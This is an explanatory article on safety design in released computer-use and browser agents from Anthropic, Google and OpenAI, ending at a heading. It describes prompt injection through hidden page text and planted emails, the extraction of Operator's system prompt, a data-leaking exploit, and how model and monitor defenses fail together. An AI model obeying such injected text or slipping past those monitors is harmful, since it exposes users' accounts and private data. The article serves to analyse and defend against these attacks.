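# Trained behavior and product guardrails in released computer-use agents

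## What computer-use agents do and where their safeguards sit

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a browser or desktop as a person would, reading the screen, clicking, scrolling and typing. A browser agent works only inside a web browser. Anthropic opened its computer-use feature to developers in October 2024, and Google, OpenAI and Perplexity followed with agents that shop, fill in forms and handle email. These companies train safety habits into the model and build restrictions into the software around it. How much they rely on each has changed from one release to the next.

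### The working loop

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind the company's web agent Operator, describes how the model works in a loop. The model receives a screenshot of the browser, reasons in text about the next step while taking earlier screenshots and actions into account, and then produces an action such as clicking or typing. The loop repeats with a new screenshot until the task is complete or the agent needs the user.

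The model outputs requests, and a separate program turns them into real mouse and keyboard input in the browser. Examples in OpenAI's developer guide include requests to click at the point x = 405, y = 157 and then type "penguin". Most of the safeguards in these products depend on this separation, because software can inspect what goes into the model and discard what comes out.

Some agents receive a picture of the page, while others receive its text and a list of its buttons and fields. OpenAI recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write a short script that operates the interface. One script can contain several actions or a loop, so the environment that runs it has to apply the permission rules.

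An agent's errors are more worrying than a chatbot's because an agent can do harm directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, points out that a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output. If an agent gets a name wrong, for example, it can send an email with the mistake in it. It can also place the wrong order, make the wrong payment or delete the wrong file.

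### Three sources of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied Operator, sorts risks by the party at fault. The user may ask for something harmful, such as an order of regulated chemicals. The model may make a mistake while carrying out a harmless request. The website may attack the agent, typically through prompt injection, which is text or images in a page, email or file meant to make the agent follow someone other than its user.

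The second and third sources overlap. OpenAI also counts prompt injection among the model's mistakes, since a hostile page does no harm until the model acts on it. The overlap helps the defender because a check meant to catch an order for the wrong shoe size can also catch an order that an attacker planted. OpenAI describes such checks as "speed bumps" for attackers, a suitably modest claim. They are nearly useless against the first source, because a user who wants the harmful result will approve it. In that case, the developer has to rely on refusals, blocked sites and later review of how people use the product.

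### Trained behavior, monitors and product guardrails

Trained behavior is a safety habit that training puts into the model's weights. For example, when OpenAI moved Operator to a version of its o3 model, it fine-tuned that model on datasets meant to teach it when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. Such a habit can extend to cases that nobody listed in advance, so a model that has learned to ask before buying will probably ask in a shop that never appeared in its training. Operator asked in 92% of the test cases that called for confirmation. More training can raise that figure, but it can't guarantee that the model will always ask.

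A monitor is a separate model that inspects screens, pages or proposed actions and can pause or block the agent. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, its browser extension has one classifier for incoming content and another that checks each action before it runs. A monitor can catch problems the main model misses. It is also quick to update, and OpenAI spoke of adding newly found attack patterns to Operator's monitor within hours.

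Both a safeguard's recall and its false alarm rate matter. Recall is the share of cases requiring action in which the safeguard acts. False alarms matter because few people will keep using an agent that stops on harmless pages. Even a monitor that does well on both measures offers no guarantee, because it is also a learned model, and a page that fools the agent may fool the monitor too. OpenAI acknowledges that many of its safeguard layers rely on machine learning and that robustness against deliberate attack remains an open research problem.

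A product guardrail is a restriction that software or the interface enforces regardless of what the model outputs. OpenAI's developer guide gives a very small example, a practice task with a fictional parcel-pickup page. The program between the model and the browser passes on only screenshots and left clicks inside one particular control. It checks the position again at the moment of the click, in case the page has changed since the approval. Even if an injected instruction completely persuaded the model, the program would not pass on any typing.

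That is a guarantee as long as the code has no bugs, but it covers only what code can detect. A list of permitted sites cannot separate a hostile comment from a friendly one on the same site. A program can detect a click on "place order", but it cannot check whether the shoes in the cart are the ones the user wanted.

### The safeguards in use

Seven safeguards recur across the products. Several combine training with software, so a user cannot tell from a safeguard's name alone how far to rely on it.

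A *high-stakes refusal* is when an agent declines a lawful task because a mistake would be too harmful. For example, Operator's model was trained to refuse requests to make bank transfers or decide on job applications. Because this is trained behavior, the model can fail to refuse.

A *blocked site category* is a class of websites that the product prevents the agent from visiting. Operator's list covered many gambling sites, adult entertainment, and drug and gun retailers. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its own list includes every site in the categories it blocks, so an agent may still be able to reach some of them.

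A *site permission* is a user's or administrator's decision to allow or block the agent on a particular website. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a choice between allowing a single action, always allowing actions on the site, and declining. Under "always allow", the agent still needs approval to download a file, enter potentially sensitive information or grant an authorization.

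In a *confirmation*, the agent pauses to ask the user to approve a specific action, such as submitting an order, before taking it. In Operator, this pause depended on the model's training. A developer can also enforce it in software by requiring a function to return approval before the action runs.

In *takeover mode*, the user operates the agent's browser directly, for example to type a password, while the agent stops viewing the screen. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) states that Operator neither collects nor screenshots what the user enters in this mode. The model is trained to ask the user to take over, so the protection begins only if the model asks or the user takes over unprompted.

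*Watch mode* pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as email, if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. The software can check that someone is at the keyboard with the right page open, but not that they are paying attention.

*Logged-out mode* lets the agent browse without the user's existing cookies and signed-in accounts. OpenAI offered it in Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the mode is meant to leave a successful attacker with less data to take and fewer accounts to act through. OpenAI has since retired Atlas (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*).

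### Buying shoes and emailing the receipt

OpenAI used the purchase of a pair of shoes to explain its policy for Operator. Suppose that the user also wants the agent to email the receipt to a colleague who will reimburse the cost. With safeguards drawn from several products, the task would run like this:

1. The user types the request. The model could refuse here, but shoes are lawful and the stakes are low, so it goes ahead. A request to buy shares would have ended at this point, because OpenAI barred Operator from trading stocks.
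2. The agent searches and opens a shop. The product compares the address with its blocked site categories, and a site permission decides whether the agent may work there. Comparing prices needs no account, so logged-out mode would cost the user nothing.
3. The agent reads the product page. One of the customer reviews contains hidden text telling it to look up the user's recent emails. Now the trained habit of ignoring such text has to work, or else the monitor has to catch what the habit missed.
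4. The shop wants a login and a card number. The agent asks the user to take over, and takes no screenshots until the user hands control back.
5. The cart is ready. A confirmation shows the order, and the user has a chance to notice the wrong size before paying.
6. The agent opens the user's email. Watch mode pauses it if the user wanders off.
7. The receipt sits in a draft. A second confirmation lets the user check the recipient before the message leaves.

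The third step is the most worrying. The user has already approved the shop, so the site-based guardrails offer no further protection, and stopping an attack at this step depends on two learned systems recognizing it. If both fail, the later checks may still limit the damage, but only if the attack includes an action that triggers one of them.

The sequence also varies by product. As of November 2026, Anthropic's permissions guide prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases regardless of the user's permissions, so the user would have to place the order at step 5.

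### Where the browser runs

The damage from a successful attack depends heavily on which accounts and files the agent can access, and that depends on whose machine runs the browser.

Operator and its successor, ChatGPT agent, used a remote browser hosted by OpenAI, so the user's own tabs, saved passwords and files stayed out of it. An attacker could still reach whatever the user had brought in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) names as targets the sites where the user has logged the agent in and connectors, which are links to outside services such as Google Drive. Text already in the conversation was also exposed. Operator's settings included a button to log out of all sites at once, which suggests that a login could outlast the task that needed it.

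Claude in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet work in the user's own browser, as Atlas did. The agent can use every account the user is already signed in to. This is convenient, but it also makes a failure more harmful, because an attacker who controls the agent can read those accounts and act in the user's name. Screenshots capture whatever is visible in the tabs where Claude is working, even if it is unrelated to the task.

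Developers can set hard limits on what an agent can do. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that its agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or access other programs on the computer. These limits don't protect a webmail account in a signed-in tab. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, which leaves users to set up manually some of the isolation that a remote browser provides by default.

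The third place is an environment that a software developer supplies and connects to the model through an API (a programming interface). An attacker can then reach whatever the developer left inside, such as credentials, internal sites, files, or an open network connection. That can be almost nothing, as on the parcel page, or an entire computer. The trained behavior comes with the model, and OpenAI runs some safety checks in the API, but the developer has to build most of the product guardrails. OpenAI advises developers to use an isolated browser or virtual machine, keep an allow list of sites and actions, require user approval for consequential steps, and treat everything on the screen as untrusted.

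### What developers disclose

Most published figures for these safeguards come from the companies that sell the agents, and the test sets behind them are generally not public. Anthropic reports an attack success rate (the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) below 0.08% for Claude in Chrome with its Claude Opus 4.8 model. The attacks came from internal testing and used techniques already known to work. The figure is decent evidence that the extension resists those techniques but weak evidence that it would resist new ones, and Anthropic warns that novel attacks may fall outside its evaluations. OpenAI's test sets for Operator ranged in size from 31 injection scenarios, all of which had worked on some earlier version of the model, to 607 tasks for testing confirmations.

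The published measurements also mostly cover what is easy to score. OpenAI's two system cards contain rates for refusals and confirmations but none for watch mode, and the injection scores for ChatGPT agent cover only the model, not the monitors and other defenses around it. OpenAI also did not publish how often users who see a confirmation spot the mistake, though much of the design depends on their attention. SiliconANGLE (2025), covering Anthropic's browser pilot, warned of "automation bias", a tendency of computer users to ignore such prompts over time. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about Atlas, declined to trust any browser agent until security researchers had attacked these products thoroughly.

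Staufer and colleagues examined what developers disclose about 30 agents. They searched public documents, with a cutoff of December 31, 2025, for eight items per agent on safety, evaluation and social impact. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries, including 24 of the 40 for the five browser agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card for the agent itself. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because the risk depends on the tools and permissions that the product adds.

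An empty entry does not prove that a company skipped the test. Staufer and colleagues ran no experiments, and only four of the 30 agents' developers gave substantive answers to their request for corrections. A filled entry can also mislead. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists only one outside tester, SecureBio, which examined biological risks, and it lists the prompt injection tests as internal datasets. But OpenAI writes in its system card that several cybersecurity organizations also attacked the agent with prompt injections. OpenAI does not name them, and it withholds details of the attacks to avoid helping future attackers.

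## October 2024 to May 2025: Anthropic's computer use and Google's Project Mariner

Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta on October 22, 2024. Google followed in December with Project Mariner, a browser agent for a group of trusted testers. Both companies described their agents as experimental and prone to mistakes. To contain those mistakes, Anthropic left developers to build a safe environment for its model to run in, while Google supplied a finished browser extension and expected users to supervise it.

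### A clumsy agent, released early

The first version of Anthropic's computer use was much worse than people at using computers. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only screenshots, scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, while the next-best system scored 7.8%. People generally score 70–75%, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*.

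While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude stopped a long screen recording, and they lost the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. It also saw the screen as a series of still images, so it could miss a brief notification. None of these problems required an attacker. Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

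Anthropic released the feature in this state because it judged that the model did not yet pose catastrophic risks, and it preferred to start working on the safety problems of computer use then rather than first add the feature to a much more dangerous model. This reasoning is sound, but the early release put some of the burden of finding the problems on early developers and their users.

### What developers had to build

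Anthropic did not host a machine for the agent, so Claude worked on whatever machine the developer set up. Willison (2024) summed up this arrangement as "You provide the computer" in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*.

Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, the documentation from the launch period, recommends four precautions:

- Run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or container (an isolated software environment) with minimal privileges, so that an attack or accident does not damage the rest of the system.
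- Keep sensitive data, such as login details, away from the model.
- Limit internet access to a list of approved domains.
- Ask a person to confirm consequential decisions and anything that requires consent, such as accepting cookies, making a payment or agreeing to terms of service.

A developer could turn these into product guardrails, but Anthropic only recommended them, and a careless developer could skip them all.

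Anthropic reduced the work with a reference implementation, a sample setup that included a container, the tools and a web interface and handled much of the isolation. Limiting websites needed more thought, because Claude could also have tools for editing files and running shell commands. If a developer restricted only the browser to approved domains, a shell command could still contact any other address, so the restriction had to cover the machine's whole network connection.

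Developers who wanted a person to approve consequential actions had to decide which actions those were and write the check themselves. A later version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Computer use*, includes a simplified sample of the loop that passes requests between Claude and the computer. By default the sample stops after ten rounds to prevent runaway costs, but it has no step in which a person approves an action.

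Anthropic told developers to avoid giving the model login details, but many useful tasks require an account. For these, the later documentation suggests putting the username and password in a labeled part of the prompt, and warns that working in logged-in applications increases the risk from prompt injection. Claude can then read and repeat the password, so instructions on a hostile page could get Claude to reveal it. Takeover mode would avoid this, but developers had to build it themselves.

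Anthropic explained the precautions by warning that in some circumstances Claude would follow commands on a web page or in an image even if they conflicted with the user's instructions. It also asked developers to inform end users of the risks and obtain their consent before enabling the feature. This consent gives users little protection, because someone using a developer's app can't inspect the container or the list of domains and has to trust that the developer set them up properly.

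### What Anthropic supplied

In a passage that Willison quoted from the model card addendum for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it had built internal test sets of prompt injection attacks and trained the model on adversarial interactions.

The passage defines prompt injection as an attack by a malicious user. It claims that the model had become better at recognizing adversarial prompts from a user and following the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. But a computer-use agent can also encounter a hostile web page while working for an honest user. Learning to resist malicious users may well help with this, but the passage gives no figures to show it.

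Most of the monitoring Anthropic announced at launch was meant to catch customers with bad intentions. New classifiers could identify when a customer was using the feature and whether harm was occurring. With a US election two weeks away, Anthropic also had systems that nudged Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains or interacting with government websites. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, tests before the launch found that computer use could help people produce and distribute spam, so the company reserved the option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

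Spam is hard to detect from a single interaction because one request to post a comment looks normal, even if it is one of ten thousand. Anthropic therefore used a method that summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, so that human reviewers can see patterns across many sessions. These safeguards protect the public from customers who misuse the agent, but they do little for an honest user whose agent has just read a malicious web page.

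That user got more help when Anthropic began to run classifiers on screenshots. The launch documentation did not mention them, but the version for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models explains how they work:

1. The developer's program sends Claude a new screenshot.
2. Anthropic's classifiers automatically check it for a possible prompt injection.
3. If they find one, they steer Claude to ask the user for confirmation before it takes the next action.
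4. Claude replies with a question instead of a click, and the developer's program has to show that question to someone.

The sample loop happens to handle Claude's questions safely because it ends the run after any reply without an action request. The agent would stop even if the developer had written no code to handle questions.

This monitor is fairly weak because the classifiers steer Claude toward asking the user but don't block the action themselves. It works only if Claude asks and the user recognizes the attack from the question. Anthropic let customers opt out by contacting the company, since some applications have nobody available to answer. This is understandable, but mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed when an agent runs unattended.

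With these classifiers, Anthropic took over part of the job of detecting attacks, but it still told developers to isolate the agent from sensitive data and actions.

### Early injection scores

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* discusses prompt injection in computer use. In May 2025, for the system card of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic (2025) expanded the test set to about 600 scenarios. These covered coding platforms, web browsers and everyday work such as managing email, according to the description Willison (2025) quoted in *System Card*. The attacks used elements of the agent's surroundings, such as pop-ups and hidden text. Anthropic reported the share of attacks that failed, which is 100% minus the attack success rate.

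| Model | Attacks prevented without safeguards | Attacks prevented with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 74% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 86% |

The safeguards included systems that, according to Anthropic, could stop Claude when they detected an attempt to manipulate it. With the safeguards, the attack success rate for Opus 4 fell from 29% to 11%. This is a large improvement but still a poor result for an agent that might read dozens of pages and emails in a day, because one successful attack can be enough to leak a password.

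The trained behavior improved less, if at all. Willison pointed out that Sonnet 3.7 without safeguards had done better than the newer Opus 4, though a gap of three percentage points on about 600 scenarios could be chance. These results give no reason to think that a more capable model had become better at ignoring hostile text on its own.

The scores are also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic later published results by number of attempts, and VentureBeat reported them for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An attacker who controls a web page can often revise the text and wait for another visit, so the rate for repeated attempts may be more realistic.

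All of these numbers are now out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent test scenarios. The 2025 and 2026 results come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend.

In its 2026 documentation, *Computer use tool*, Anthropic still warns developers that instructions on web pages may override the user's, and recommends an isolated machine, restricted access to data, approved domains and human confirmation.

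### Mariner in the active tab

Google announced Mariner in December 2024 in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*. It was a prototype Chrome extension that read the screen's pixels and the page's text, code, images and forms, then operated the page for the user. It scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of complete tasks on real websites, but Google acknowledged that it was slow and not always accurate.

Mariner could type, scroll or click only in the active tab, the one in front of the user. The AI Agent Index also documented a chat sidebar and visible reasoning steps, so the user could read the agent's explanation beside the page it was acting on.

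This restriction let a user who saw Mariner open the wrong product step in before it did anything else. But like a site permission, it offered no protection from hostile instructions in a review on the page where Mariner was working, and the user may not have been watching.

Google added a confirmation step for sensitive actions, giving a purchase as its example. MediaPost's *Google Tests Project Mariner* reports that the agent could fill the shopping basket, but the human had to confirm the order. Google's announcement did not list the other actions that required approval. It also did not specify who entered payment details or accepted terms of service. Google set out rules for those steps in its help page for the later cloud version.

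Google relied on training to resist prompt injection. It was still working to teach the model to put the user's instructions ahead of instructions from emails, documents or websites. Google published no attack success rate with this statement, even though the prototype was an extension that operated in the browser people used every day.

### Ten tasks on cloud machines

The active-tab design prevented the user from doing anything else in the browser while Mariner worked. In Sequoia Capital's *Google I/O Afterparty*, a podcast recorded shortly after Google's developer conference in May 2025, Jaclyn Konzelmann of Google Labs said that testers had at first enjoyed watching the agent take control but soon asked to have their browsers back.

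Google responded by moving the agent to virtual machines in the cloud. Adult subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan in the United States could now run up to ten tasks at the same time, according to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*. Google ran the service until May 4, 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026).

A user typed a task into a web page and could do other work while Mariner carried it out on a virtual machine. Mariner showed a live view and wrote a list of its steps, and the user could pause, cancel or take over at any point. If Mariner needed help, it stopped and put the task under "Needs attention", where the user could enter an answer. The user could replay the agent's actions after the task ended.

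Google also spelled out more of the steps that required a person:

- Mariner was supposed to request confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as accepting terms of service or completing a financial transaction.
- On certain websites, or when a task called for passwords or payment details, it might pause and prompt the user to take over and enter them directly.
- It was supposed to recognize and decline some prohibited tasks.

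Google warned that Mariner might not always ask for confirmation or recognize a prohibited task, and it called the safety features supplementary. The confirmation step therefore seems to have depended on Mariner recognizing when to ask.

Running Mariner on its own machine kept it out of the user's other tabs, but it could still reach private information. An optional companion extension could see which tabs the user had open. The user could select one, such as a recipe, and Mariner would revisit that site on its own machine. In one example from Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner*, the agent searches an email inbox for a furniture order and then looks on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help, for someone to assemble the furniture. In another, it finds a family recipe in Google Drive and adds the missing ingredients to an Instacart order.

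These tasks are useful, but they give an agent that reads pages written by strangers access to private messages or files. A hostile listing could contain instructions for the agent to go back to the inbox and copy something from it. In the prototype, that detour would have appeared on the user's screen. With ten tasks running, a user who watches one live view at a time sees at most about a tenth of the activity as it happens.

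Playback can show that Mariner sent a message to the wrong person, but only after the message has arrived. The recordings also need careful handling, because anyone with the link to a shared task can see every step except those the user took over, which appear as a blank screen.

Google also let users teach Mariner a task by recording and narrating a demonstration, then review and edit the saved steps before running the task again. This review is a sensible check on the plan, but the website may have changed since the recording, and a user who has seen a task succeed several times will probably watch it less closely.

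### The person supervising

Anthropic assumed in its design that a competent developer would isolate the agent and find someone to approve its important actions. It could advise the developer to review Claude's actions and logs, but it often had no direct contact with the person approving them and could not know whether that person understood the task or had time to read the request. Anthropic's recommended uses at launch included background research and automated software testing, which people often leave to run unattended. For those uses, a well-isolated machine matters more than an approval step, because there may be nobody present to respond.

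The first version of Mariner relied on an ordinary user sitting at the screen. The user needed no security training, but had to be attentive enough to notice a wrong click and willing to give up the browser for a while. That inconvenience helped keep the user watching, so supervision weakened when Google removed it.

On its help page for the cloud version, Google asked users to supervise the agent closely during important tasks, on websites with sensitive access or data, and wherever an unintended action could do harm. It said its safety features were no substitute for active oversight. Konzelmann, however, described users who wanted to hand over a task and check a summary at the end. She had done much the same herself, starting three tasks before going back to a document.

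Her approach is reasonable for some tasks. When she asked Mariner to find party favors for her daughter's birthday, it returned links to five items, which she could check before buying anything. A bad suggestion would waste a minute of her time. But a user needs to check a payment or an email before the agent sends it, and a user who is busy with another document will do so only if the agent stops and asks.

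## January to June 2025: OpenAI's Operator

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. A user could start several tasks at once, such as ordering a mug on Etsy while booking a campsite. A user can't closely watch several tasks at once, so OpenAI had to decide in advance which steps Operator could take alone and when it had to stop and ask.

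### Sorting tasks by the cost of a mistake

OpenAI distinguished between tasks, which are the user's goals, and actions, which are the steps the model takes to reach them. For example, buying shoes is a task, while searching for them and completing the purchase are actions. OpenAI rated both by the harm they could do to the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse the result.

Treating risky tasks and risky actions separately is useful because a harmless task often contains only one or two risky actions. When shopping, for example, Operator can do most of the work freely and stop just before the payment. Trading stocks is risky as a whole, so OpenAI wanted Operator to refuse it outright.

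OpenAI did not publish a scoring formula, but its examples fall into four groups:

| Response | Examples | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Free action | Searching for a product, adding it to a cart | Nothing |
| Confirmation | Making a purchase, sending an email, deleting a calendar event | The model's training and standing instructions |
| Watch mode | Any work on an email or financial site | Software that pauses the agent when the user leaves |
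| High-stakes refusal | Bank transfers, stock trades, decisions on job applications | The model's training |

Operator could buy shoes after asking the user, since the wrong pair is only an annoyance and the buyer can usually return it. A large transfer to the wrong party is harmful and hard to undo. OpenAI gave this as an example of a severe mistake and trained Operator to decline banking transactions even if the user was willing to approve them.

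OpenAI wrote that it would "fully restrict" the model from tasks such as trading stocks, but on a synthetic test set, Operator refused high-stakes tasks with a recall of 94%, so it failed to refuse about one in 17. Watch mode and a confirmation request might still have stopped a bank transfer that Operator failed to refuse. But the same model controls both refusals and confirmation requests, so if it misclassifies a transfer as low-stakes, it may also fail to request approval.

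Watch mode applies to a whole site because some harm happens without an obvious risky action. With email, OpenAI worried that Operator might inadvertently share sensitive information, which could happen during an ordinary-looking step. Supervising the whole visit is a sensible precaution, but it removes much of the convenience, because a user could not leave Operator to sort an inbox while doing something else.

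### When Operator had to ask

Within days of the launch, the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained Operator's system prompt. Willison (2025) published extracts in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* and found them more informative than the official documentation.

These instructions required Operator to ask for approval before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account management and moving files. It was not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart.

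This is a good rule for shopping because the agent asks only once, when the whole order is on the screen. If it asked before every click, the user would soon start approving without reading.

The 2025 confirmation rule works less well when an intermediate step can do harm. For example, a web page can receive text as the agent types it, before anyone presses a submit button. The rule did not cover this, but a later OpenAI developer guide counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it and calls for confirmation before the typing starts.

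The system prompt also required Operator to ignore any instructions on the screen and to check with the user before following instructions from emails or websites. These rules conflict if read literally. In practice, Operator could describe the instructions to the user and let them decide, which is reasonable because people sometimes do want an agent to follow the steps in an email.

OpenAI's own example of a successful defense shows the weakness of relying on user confirmation. A user asked Operator to check their email, and the inbox contained a message whose title presented it as instructions for OpenAI Operator, with a link to a survey. Operator correctly asked before opening the link, but it described the message as an email from the user and the survey as something the user had requested. A hurried person is more likely to approve a request that appears to be their own, so confirmation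 can fail even when the agent asks for it.

A system prompt is also only text, so the model may fail to follow it. Willison was amused that OpenAI kept Operator from solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, simply by telling it that the user had to take over.

### Passwords and blocked sites

Operator was also supposed to request takeover mode for logins and payment details. This protected the password, but once the user handed back control, Operator could read the messages, addresses and order history in the account. A hostile page could then try to make Operator disclose this information.

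Operator also protected card numbers only partly. It did not record a card number that the user typed during a takeover, but its system prompt explicitly allowed it to transcribe ID documents and credit cards that appeared in images.

OpenAI relied more on product guardrails for harmful requests. It blocked some categories of site and ran automated checks on conversations in real time that could warn or block the user. Software and human reviewers also looked for prohibited activity afterward.

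Blocked sites and trained refusals complement each other well because they fail for different reasons. A blocklist works however the user words a request, but it misses any shop that isn't on it. A trained model may recognize such a shop but still comply if the request is cleverly worded. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 97% of requests involving illicit activities or prohibited purchases and all requests to search for sensitive personal data. The harmful request came at the start of some test conversations and partway through others.

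### Thirteen errors in 100 tasks

To find out how often Operator made mistakes, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday uses, such as purchases and email management. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong recipient
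- two cases in which the model wrongly removed labels from many emails at once
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

None of these five cases involved an attacker. All of them fall under the system prompt's rule on external side effects, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would have asked first every time.

OpenAI separately tested whether the model asked for confirmation on 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action. With its safeguards, the model had an average recall of 92%. If each task counts equally, it failed to ask in about 49 tasks.

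OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%. Applied to the five serious mistakes, this leaves

5 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.5 serious mistakes per 100 tasks,

or one in every 200. Someone who gave Operator two tasks a day would expect one about every three months. That may be tolerable for grocery orders, but it is a poor record for medication reminders.

The estimate is rough because five events in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 1.6% and 11%. The figure after confirmations could therefore be between 0.2 and 1.1 per 100 tasks.

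The 90% also needs an attentive user. OpenAI did not explain how it arrived at the number, but it is close to the 92% recall, which would be the reduction if users caught every mistake put in front of them. Suppose instead that they notice only a share *u*. The number of serious mistakes left per 100 tasks is then

5 × (1 − 0.92 × *u*).

If users pay perfect attention, this gives 0.4 mistakes per 100 tasks. If they notice 80% of the mistakes, it gives 1.3, and if they notice half, 2.7. Raising the recall to 100% would help users who notice only half very little, since it would lower their figure only to 2.5.

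A user is more likely to notice the wrong dish in a food order than an incorrect date. Operator also wrote its own confirmation questions, so if it had misread the screen, its question could repeat the error. It was particularly bad at copying long strings, such as Bitcoin wallet addresses. It usually read them off the screen instead of using copy and paste, and it got characters wrong, which users would probably miss because hardly any would check such a string character by character.

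### Thirty-one attacks and a monitor

OpenAI tested Operator's resistance to prompt injection in stages. Its staff first attacked a version with no safeguards and stood ready to step in before it did real harm. OpenAI then added some protections and gave access to outside testers in 20 countries. These testers had to avoid harming anyone, so some built mock websites, databases and emails. OpenAI acknowledged that, with this restriction, their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks.

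It then assembled 31 attack scenarios that software could score automatically.

| Version of the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No mitigations | 62% |
| Instructions in the prompt only | 47% |
| Final trained model | 23% |

Warning the model about hostile text helped somewhat, and training it to resist such text helped more. The final model still followed the attacker's instructions in about seven of the 31 scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and considered only one truly concerning. OpenAI's monitor caught that case, which also involved a site under watch mode.

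It is hard to tell from these scores how well Operator would resist attacks on the open web. OpenAI chose the test attacks because they had worked on older versions of the model, so they were harder to resist than a random sample of clumsy attempts. But the company already knew about them when it prepared the final model, and a real attacker can try new ones.

The monitor missed one of 77 attacks from the testing sessions, a borderline case that failed against Operator. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use.

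OpenAI reports the monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that were real attacks, as 90%. The two samples combined don't produce this figure, since 76 real alarms and 46 false ones give a precision of 62%. OpenAI probably used a different mix of screens. Precision depends heavily on that mix, so 90% is a poor guide to what a user would experience.

After testers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% within a day. The 99% figure applies to a monitor that OpenAI had just updated in response to such discoveries, so 79% may be a better estimate of its recall on a new kind of attack.

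### What the layers add up to

An injection has to fool the model and get past the monitor. The model followed 23% of the attacks in its test, and the monitor missed 1.3% of those in its own (one in 77). If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.23 × 0.013 ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%.

The model and the monitor probably don't fail independently, meaning that a page that fools the model is more likely than other attacks to escape the monitor. Both are learned models that process the same screen, so an attack that resembles a routine checkout step may get past both. Attackers can also revise an attack until it works on the whole product, which selects for pages that beat both layers.

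How much this matters depends on the overlap. At worst, every attack that escapes the monitor also fools the model:

| Attacks that the monitor misses | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3%, after the update | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 21%, before the update | 4.8% | 21% |

The table is based on the assumption that the two test sets contained the same kind of attacks, which may be wrong. Even so, 0.3% is the lowest of four defensible figures, and the highest is 70 times as large.

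OpenAI's data contain no case in which both layers failed, but they cover only 77 attacks, so the true rate of joint failure could plausibly be as high as about 4%.

Confirmations and watch mode can reduce the damage further. They are more independent of the other layers because a person may notice something that two models missed.

At least one outside researcher got past all of these defenses at once. GBHackers' *ChatGPT Operator Prompt Injection Exploit Leaks Private Data* (2025) reports that Rehberger could make Operator reveal email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses from accounts where the user was logged in. He had paid for a month of ChatGPT Pro to try the released product (Embrace The Red, *ChatGPT Operator*), and he shared his findings with OpenAI. One demonstration cannot establish a rate, but it shows that the defenses did fail together in practice.

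OpenAI says it generally responds to such findings by updating its defenses for new techniques and paying researchers who show a realistic way for an attack to expose a user's data.

The monitor's false alarms also add up over a task. It flagged 0.34% of harmless screens. In a task of 50 screens, the chance of at least one needless pause is

1 − (1 − 46/13,704)^50 ≈ 15%.

This again assumes that false alarms are independent. They probably cluster on certain pages, such as emails full of instructions, so many users would see fewer pauses and some would see many more.

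One unnecessary pause in every six or seven long tasks is bearable. The greater problem is that real attacks are rare. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, the monitor would almost certainly catch it, but it would also flag about 34 harmless screens, so 97% of its warnings would be false. A user who has dismissed 30 false warnings will probably dismiss the next one too, even if the attack is real.

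### Refusing too much

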